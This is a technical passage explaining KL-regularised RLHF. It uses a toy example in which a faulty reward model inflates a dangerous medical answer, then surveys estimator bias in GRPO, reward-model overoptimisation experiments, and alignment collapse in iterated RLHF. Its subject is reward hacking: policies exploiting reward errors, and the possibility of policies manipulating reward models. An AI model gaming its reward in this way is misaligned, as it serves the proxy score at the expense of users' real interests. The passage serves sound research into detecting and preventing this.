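| $\beta$ | Probability of C | KL from reference (nats) | Average learned reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.010 | 0 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0.895 | 0.516 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.13 | 1.032 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 1.33 | 1.791 | −3.713 |

Even at $\beta=2$, C is almost three times as common as in the reference policy. The policy in every row is optimal for its objective, yet each has a lower true utility than the reference policy. The cause is an error in the learned reward for C, which nothing in the objective can correct.

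A reward that contains no outside information can do better. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward for a response is its own log-probability under the reference policy. The closed form then gives $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, so common responses become more common and rare ones rarer. In the example, setting $\beta=1$ squares the reference probabilities before rescaling them, which reduces C to 0.02% and raises average true utility to 0.85. This improvement is luck, because the same training would amplify C if C were the most common response. The paper shows that the gain in true reward depends on how true reward covaries with this self-reward.

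### Equal rewards keep their odds

Dividing the closed form for one response by that for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

If one response leads another by $\Delta$ in learned reward, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. C leads A by 2, so at $\beta=0.5$ its odds against A grow by a factor of $e^4\approx55$, from 1 in 60 to nearly even. At $\beta=2$ the factor is only $e\approx2.7$.

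If two responses have the same learned reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference policy. Suppose that 2% of the responses grouped under A state a wrong dose, and that the reward model scores them like the rest. Then 2% of the optimum's A responses also state a wrong dose, whatever $\beta$ is. The overall rate of wrong doses can still rise, as it does at $\beta=1$, where A goes from 60% to 66% of responses and wrong doses go from 1.20% to 1.32%. Perfect optimisation therefore leaves any harm that does not affect the learned reward at the relative rate it had after supervised fine-tuning.

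### Binary rewards and collapse

The ratio rule matters most when a checker marks each response as pass or fail, because then all passing responses have equal reward. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that repeats a single passing response forever. With a penalty, there is a unique optimum. If the reference policy passes with probability $q$, Dymetman shows that the optimum passes with probability

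$$p = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p$ approaches 1 and the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on passing. The filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference of any policy that always passes, $-\log q$ nats, and it keeps the relative rates of all passing responses. If 2% of the reference model's passing programs have a security flaw that the tests do not cover, then 2% of the filtered model's programs have one too.

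The optimal policy's pass rate depends on the reference policy as well as on $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ reveals little by itself. A target pass rate of 90% requires $\beta\approx0.23$ if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and $\beta\approx0.45$ if it passes half the time. With $\beta=0.23$, the optimal policy in the second case would pass about 99% of the time.

Real networks may not be able to represent the filtered model, because it has to coordinate choices across the whole text. A small $\beta$ then favours whichever available policy passes most often, however little it resembles the filtered model. Dymetman compares two policies in a toy problem with five outputs. The first passes 93% of the time and is close to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07 (the largest gap between the probabilities that the policy and the filtered model give to any event).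 The second passes 98% of the time, but its distance is 0.54. For small enough $\beta$, the second scores higher on the objective.

He then trained a model to generate three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, using a checker that passes the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The model chose the last token based only on the middle one, so it could not represent the link between first and last tokens in the filtered model. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token three times. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on one of those three. The collapsed policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, while another policy of the same form was closer, at 0.37. Results were similar across different random reference models.

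A model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small $\beta$ when exact gradient descent started from the reference policy, so this failure does not always come from a limited network. Larger language models may collapse for the same reason, though Dymetman acknowledges that this is a qualitative prediction. If it is right, the rate of the security flaw in the earlier example no longer stays at 2%. A policy collapsed onto a handful of programs might never produce the flaw or might produce it nearly every time, depending on which programs remain.

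### A safer reference policy on harmful prompts

Because the optimum inherits its relative rates from the reference policy, developers can also change the optimum by changing the reference. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, object that the usual penalty keeps the model close to the supervised model even on harmful prompts, where the supervised model may give harmful answers. In their proposal, E-RLHF, the policy still responds to the original prompt $x$, but for harmful prompts the penalty uses the reference model's answers to a safer version $x_s$. This can be as simple as the same prompt preceded by a request to follow ethical standards. The optimum becomes

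$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the three-response example, suppose the rephrased prompt cuts the reference probability of C from 1% to 0.01% without changing the odds between A and B. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum's probability of C falls from 42% to 0.7%. This is a large improvement with the same faulty reward, but C is still 72 times as likely as under the new reference.

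Su and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a version of RLHF that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their modified version gave harmful answers to 23.5% of plain harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, compared with 27.5% for ordinary DPO. It scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 for the supervised model. Adding the safety request to every prompt, harmful or not, made safety worse.

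E-RLHF depends on identifying harmful prompts, which Su and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it addresses harmful requests better than harmful answers to innocent ones. A question about persistent pain is not a harmful prompt, so the method would probably leave it unchanged and the 42% would stay the same.

### Three estimates of the penalty

All of this assumes that the software follows the gradient of the stated objective. No program can sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate the KL divergence from the responses they sample. Write $\ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ for the log of the density ratio. Three estimators, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, are in common use:

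$$K_1=\ell, \qquad K_2=\tfrac12\ell^2, \qquad K_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$$

The average of $K_1$ over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. $K_3$ has the same average because $e^{-\ell}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ averages to 1 under the policy. Developers often prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative, again by $\log t\le t-1$, and usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of $K_2$ is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar.

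An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Developers can put it in one of two places. If they subtract it from the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$, as it does with any reward. If they add it to the loss, the software differentiates the estimator itself but ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. The full gradient of an average needs both parts:

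$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k(\ell)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k'(\ell)\,\nabla\log\pi]}_{\text{in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k(\ell)\,\nabla\log\pi]}_{\text{in the reward}}$$

The target is $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi]$. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, the calculations are short:

- $K_1$ in the loss has $k'=1$, so its expected gradient is zero. In the reward it gives the target exactly.
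- $K_2$ in the loss has $k'=\ell$, which gives the target exactly even though the estimator's own value is biased. In the reward, subtracting the loss part from the full gradient leaves $\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tfrac12\ell^2]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$.
- $K_3$ in the loss has $k'=1-e^{-\ell}$. The 1 averages to zero, and the rest gives $-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In the reward, $K_3$ gives the target minus that same gradient.

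So $K_1$ in the loss amounts to no penalty. In the three-response example, the policy would move towards always giving C, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Using $K_3$ in the reward is worse than using no penalty in that it acts like an objective with no maximum, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The last term grows without limit as the policy's probability of even one response that the reference policy gives approaches zero, so training can keep improving the objective by making such a response ever rarer.

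### The penalty in GRPO

The third faulty combination, $K_3$ in the loss, is the version in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. If each response is a single unit, the effective objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. At its maximum, $r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\mu$ for every response, so

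$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mu-r(y)}$$

with $\mu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, this gives $\mu\approx3.006$ and probabilities of 0.150 for A, 0.078 for B and 0.773 for C. Average true utility is −7.5, about twice as bad as at the intended optimum. At $\beta=2$, C gets 14% instead of 2.9%.

Monitoring might not reveal the substitution. The average of $K_3$ is a correct estimate of the intended divergence, so a logged KL curve would be accurate. The intended objective computed from that curve would have risen from 0.825 at the start to 0.994, not far below its maximum of 1.127.

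The substitution also matters when the reward model is right. Suppose the learned reward for C is its true utility of −10. At $\beta=0.5$, the intended optimum produces C about once in 270 billion responses, because the reward gap enters through an exponential. With $K_3$ in the loss, the gap appears only in a denominator, and C appears about once in 2,300 responses. A guarantee of C's rarity that relies on the closed form therefore does not transfer to a policy trained with GRPO's penalty. Responses with equal rewards still keep their relative odds from the reference policy, since the denominator is the same for both.

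### What happens in training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived these results for $K_1$ and $K_3$ and tested all four combinations. They first used a small model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true gradient, and found that only $K_1$ in the reward had low bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

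With $K_1$ in the loss, some Qwen runs and most Llama runs became unstable, probably because a term that averages zero still adds noise. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the derivation predicts. With $K_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ that Shah and colleagues tried. They suggest high bias and variance as the cause, and the missing maximum may also contribute.

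Training was stable with both $K_3$ in the loss and $K_1$ in the reward, but $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. $K_3$ in the loss kept $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ lower, which fits the derivation, but Shah and colleagues say this does not explain the difference in performance.

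Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient for $K_1$ and $K_3$, and in a test with Qwen both versions beat using $K_3$ only in the loss. All four single placements are biased when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. Two of these placements, $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss, still stabilised such runs when training without a penalty was unstable.

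These experiments measured accuracy, not harm, and used a checker instead of a learned reward. They are good evidence that the choice of estimator changes the resulting model, but they did not test whether it makes real models more harmful, as it does in the three-response example.

### Tokens and groups

Language models produce responses one token at a time, and software usually computes the penalty for each token separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this omits the effect of early tokens on which tokens can follow, and therefore on how far later parts of the response diverge from the reference policy. In the correct gradient, the penalty on token $i$ is $\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\ell_j$, the sum of the log ratios $\ell_j$ for that token and all later ones, multiplied by $\beta$. When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient for token $i$ includes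 only that token's own term. This is also true of $K_2$, so $K_2$ in the loss is exact for whole responses but not token by token.

Suppose a response opens with a reassuring phrase that the reference policy also uses often, but the trained policy usually follows it with dangerous advice. The opening has a log ratio near zero, so the local penalty does not discourage it. The correct gradient would, because the trained policy diverges from the reference policy after that opening. Yao and colleagues add the missing sum in a method called FRPO. In their main large-model test on mathematics, it raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, with less drift from the reference policy than the usual penalties in the loss.

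GRPO also changes the reward part of the objective. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, Yao and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is that of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This multiplies the reward's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ but leaves the penalty's unchanged. The factor is 2 on a prompt with a 50% pass rate and about 10 on one with a pass rate of 1% or 99%, so the same $\beta$ is effectively five times weaker at those extremes. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor grows faster than the slope of the penalty, so for any $\beta$, the reward's gradient outweighs the penalty's once $p$ is close enough to 1.

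Normalisation also complicates the remedy that worked for Shah and colleagues. Their main experiments compared each response with the average of the others but did not divide by the standard deviation. If developers put $K_1$ in the reward before GRPO normalises it, the penalty changes the group's average and standard deviation, so the result no longer matches the intended objective. Yao and colleagues observed training collapse with this combination and recommend adding the penalty after normalisation.

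### Clipped log ratios

Some implementations also clip $\ell$ to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so that a few extreme responses do not dominate the estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* proves that this shifts the objective by at most

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

which is $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes. More prompts or more samples do not reduce this shift, because clipping changes the objective itself.

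In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, a policy that always gives C has $\ell=4.61$ and scores $3-0.5\times4.61\approx0.70$ on the intended objective. Under the clipped objective with $\tau=1$, it scores $3-0.5=2.5$. The shift of 1.80 equals the bound and is enough to make always giving C the best policy under the clipped objective.

The same paper derives a rule for choosing $\tau$ that balances this shift against sampling noise. With $n$ prompts, $K$ responses per prompt and a failure probability of $\delta$, developers should clip a fraction

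$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

of the responses. For 10,000 prompts, four responses each and $\delta=0.05$, that is 4.4%, and the fraction falls as the amount of data grows. The paper treats the rule as a heuristic when the threshold comes from the same sample as the estimate.

The rule is meant to minimise a bound on the error in estimating the objective, not to prevent harm. Suppose every prompt is the question about pain and the policy is the exact optimum at $\beta=2$. C, the dangerous answer, makes up 2.9% of responses and has by far the largest log ratio, 1.07. The rule sets $\tau$ at 0.18, the size of the log ratio for B, so it clips only C and removes more than four-fifths of the penalty on it.

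## Errors in the learned reward and how optimisation magnifies them

The exact regularised optimum has the highest learned reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. Its true utility depends on the errors in the learned reward and on whether training has made the affected outputs more likely.

### Two errors in one score

A learned reward can be wrong because the reward model misjudges what raters prefer, or because what raters prefer is not good. Write $h(y)$ for the score that would describe the raters' choices exactly. The error for a response is then

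$$r(y)-u(y) = \big(r(y)-h(y)\big) + \big(h(y)-u(y)\big)$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same distinction between a reward model that doesn't match the raters' labels and labels that don't match what people want.

In the three-response example, C has a learned reward of 3 and a true utility of −10, an error of 13. This error could have arisen in two ways. Perhaps raters would nearly always reject the dangerous advice, but saw it so rarely that the reward model scored it on its warm and confident tone. Or perhaps raters saw it often and chose it over A 88% of the time. Training produces the same policy in both cases, because the raters' choices affect the objective only through $r$. The remedies differ, because more comparisons involving C would lower its score in the first case but confirm it in the second.

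(Since comparisons leave the level of the scores open, the error figures here use the level at which A and B are exactly right.)

### The same reward model under a different policy

The mean absolute error in the example is only 0.13 under the reference policy, because C has an error of 13 but makes up 1% of responses. Training changes which responses come up. Write $e(y)=|r(y)-u(y)|$ for the size of the error and $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the density ratio. The average error under the trained policy is

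$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,e] \;\le\; \Big(\max_y w(y)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]$$

This step is a change of measure, which rewrites an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. At the optimum for $\beta=0.5$, C is 42.3 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the bound is $42.3\times0.13\approx5.5$. This matches the actual mean error because all the error is on C, the response whose probability grew most.

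With real text the maximum runs over an astronomical number of responses, and one freak ratio can make the bound useless. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a version that averages the ratios instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

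Here $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence, which weights large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example, the chi-squared divergence is 17.3, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 1.3, and the bound is 5.56.

A third version does not depend on the arbitrary constant in the rewards. For the signed error $\epsilon=r-u$,

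$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\epsilon] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\,\mathrm{SD}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\epsilon)$$

The left side is the part of the gain in learned reward that is not a gain in true utility. In the example it is 5.37, and the bound is 5.38. With extra assumptions, inequalities like these can also give a guarantee when the error is small.

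The ratios are dangerous because they depend on the errors. At the regularised optimum, $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, so probability grows by the largest factor for the responses the reward model scores highest, and overestimated responses are over-represented among those. Since the exponential is convex, $Z$ is at least $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the average learned reward under the reference policy. No ratio can therefore exceed $e^{(r_{\max}-\bar r)/\beta}$, and halving $\beta$ squares this bound.

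| $\beta$ | Cap on the density ratio | Actual ratio for C | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 42.3 | 5.50 |

The reward model's accuracy also falls, although the model itself has not changed. It ranks 96% of distinct pairs correctly under the reference policy and about 17% under the optimum at $\beta=0.5$, because most distinct pairs under the optimum include C. Average true utility falls from about 0.70 to −3.7.

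### When true utility turns down

A short calculation shows when more optimisation helps. Write $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty, and let $\pi_\lambda\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{\lambda r}$ be the regularised optimum. Differentiating gives $\partial\log\pi_\lambda(y)/\partial\lambda = r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,u)$$

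As optimisation strengthens, the average learned reward can only rise. Average true utility rises as long as it covaries positively with the learned reward among the responses the policy currently gives, and falls once that covariance becomes negative.

In the example, the covariance is already −0.18 at the reference policy, so even a little optimisation does harm. The reward model ranks 96% of pairs correctly, but covariance also depends on the size of its errors, and a loss of 10 on one response in a hundred outweighs many small gains from preferring A to B.

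If C is rarer at the start, optimisation first helps and then hurts. Let the reference policy give C only once in 10,000 responses and B 39.99% of the time, with everything else as before:

| $\beta$ | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.01% | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.858 | 0.847 |
| 0.7 | 0.22% | 0.882 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 0.917 | 0.822 |
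| 0.3 | 10.4% | 1.158 | −0.196 |

True utility peaks near $\beta=0.7$. Stronger optimisation past that point leads to overoptimisation, where learned reward still rises while true utility falls. The learned-reward column does not show this turning point, and training converges equally well on either side of it.

### Overoptimisation in the laboratory

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this curve carefully for language models. True utility is expensive to measure, because estimating average preferences after every stage of training takes a great many human judgements. They therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its "gold" score as the true utility. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models,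 from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. (In the three-response example, best-of-50 would return C about 39% of the time.) With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, they fitted these curves:

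$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The second peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not from theory, and the second probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

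Using larger proxies or training them on more comparisons delayed or softened the decline in gold score. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size of proxy, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

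Why does the gold score fall, when it could merely level off? Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. For normally distributed $X$ and $Z$, selecting responses with a high proxy score yields only a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of the apparent gain. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half the gain is real. That is disappointing but never harmful, as the gold score still rises with the proxy. (Heavy-tailed noise can behave worse.) Gao and colleagues therefore put most of the decline down to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its data, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments, giving very long answers where people would have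 preferred short ones.

Gao and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, at several strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would. At a given KL divergence, it produced a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score. In that experiment, a converged run with a penalty was therefore no better than an unconverged run without one that had moved equally far. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward-model size.

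*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports failing to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer without a gold model can see. The paper also cautions against extrapolating its results, because the policies it studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and the fitted curves might not hold for policies that could.

### How much optimisation the data can support

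Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a revision from September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The proof uses a stylised model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random share $p$ of all responses is relevant. The developer sees $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the base policy also contains no information about the rewards.

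The first half of the argument is another change of measure. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, $\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Take $P$ to be the trained policy, $Q$ the base policy and $f$ the number $t$ times the true reward above its mean. Under the base policy the reward is normal, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

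$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the square root that Gao and colleagues found empirically at small divergences.

The second half concerns information. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. On average, only a share $p$ of these responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. So the gain is also at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, however large the KL budget. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable set of comparisons achieves a gain with the same order of growth, even when the labels have Bradley–Terry noise.

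The KL budget $K$ should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ should rise by only about 2.3 nats. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the upper bound on the gain by about 8% if $p=1$.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score they could reach by optimising against each proxy, using either best-of-$N$ with $N$ up to 8,192 or the closed-form optimum to reweight a pool of sampled responses. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies of the same size. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about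 95% to 96%.

These fits rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are nearly linearly related over this range of data. For the smallest proxy, the tests could not distinguish the two. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels, and they list both as next steps.

The theorem limits how good the outcome can be, but not how bad. Its proof uses a proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the data. For such a proxy, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger budget would never do harm on average. Real reward models lack this property, which is why true reward eventually falls in practice. The study adds to the work of Gao and colleagues a reason to expect little from collecting more comparisons of the same sort. It does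 not show that a converged policy has stopped before true reward starts to fall.

### Retraining the reward model along the way

When the policy moves away from the reward model's data, developers can collect new data through iterated RLHF. They repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have raters compare them, retrain the reward model and continue optimising the policy. In the example, C is compared with another response in about 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy and 49% of pairs drawn from the optimum at $\beta=0.5$. If raters can recognise dangerous advice, a single round of new comparisons would probably correct C's score.

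Gao and colleagues use their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(a-b\log d+b\log k\big)$$

an improvement of $b\,d\log k$ over a single round. The formula must fail eventually, because it promises unlimited gains for unlimited rounds.

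It also ignores the policy's effect on the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this effect can make iterated training go wrong in a way of its own. They model it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, leads. The reward model follows by refitting its parameters $\phi$ to the policy's responses, ending at $\phi^*(\theta)$. The policy's objective is really $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

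$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J \;+\; \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J$$

Ordinary RLHF follows only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term, accounts for how the policy's responses change the next reward model. Without it, they argue, the policy moves into regions where the current reward model scores responses too highly. Retraining may correct the scores there, but by then the policy has moved to another such region. In the worst case, the new data reinforce the errors. They call the result alignment collapse.

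The steering term matters for the inference from convergence to safety because it is generally nonzero when the ordinary gradient is zero. Iterated training can therefore converge to a point that is not stationary for $F$.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In the simplest setting, where the reward model learns from scores instead of comparisons, the adjusted reward is

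$$r_\phi(y) \;-\; \gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-u(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2$$

with $\gamma$ setting the strength. An overestimated response loses reward and an underestimated one gains some, more so where a single training example would shift the score a lot. This sign is partly a product of the approximation. In the exact steering term, an overestimated response loses reward only if retraining on it would also lower the scores of the policy's responses in general. If retraining would raise them, the exact term pays the policy for the overestimate.

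The formula contains $u$, which is unavailable in practice, so a second variant estimates the error from how much the reward model's predictions changed at its last update.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with ten-dimensional actions and a known utility function. Ordinary iterated training approached the best action and then drifted away from it, while FPO converged to it. Their follow-up runs narrow the claim considerably. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse without FPO, and keeping all past data instead of only the latest examples worked nearly as well. A moderately larger buffer of past data did not reliably help.

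In the language-model test, a small Llama model chose among eight candidate responses at each of 500 steps, and a frozen copy of the same kind of model served as the rater. Another model then judged the final answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the variant that uses the rater's true preferences beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 63% of comparisons. The variant without access to those preferences won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties).

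The 63% figure overstates what developers could expect, because that variant consulted the rater about every candidate and the baseline did not. The 55% figure is fairer, and it is modest. The test compares finished models with each other, so it also does not show that the ordinary model had collapsed. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single, well-curved minimum, but this assumption failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked in the artificial task. Alignment collapse seems to be a real possibility for weak reward models with short memories, but how often it happens in large-scale training is unknown.

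### Raters who disagree

A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly can still mislead if the raters differ, even when none of them is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and varying across annotators, yet the standard method fits one score per response, as if a single person had made all the comparisons.

The natural standard for a mixed population is the average of everyone's utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that widely accepted axioms justify this standard, although the paper applies it to definite outcomes and the underlying theorem concerns lotteries. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far RLHF can fall short by this standard. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to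 $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. A larger sharpness $s$ means that users choose the higher-utility response more reliably. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

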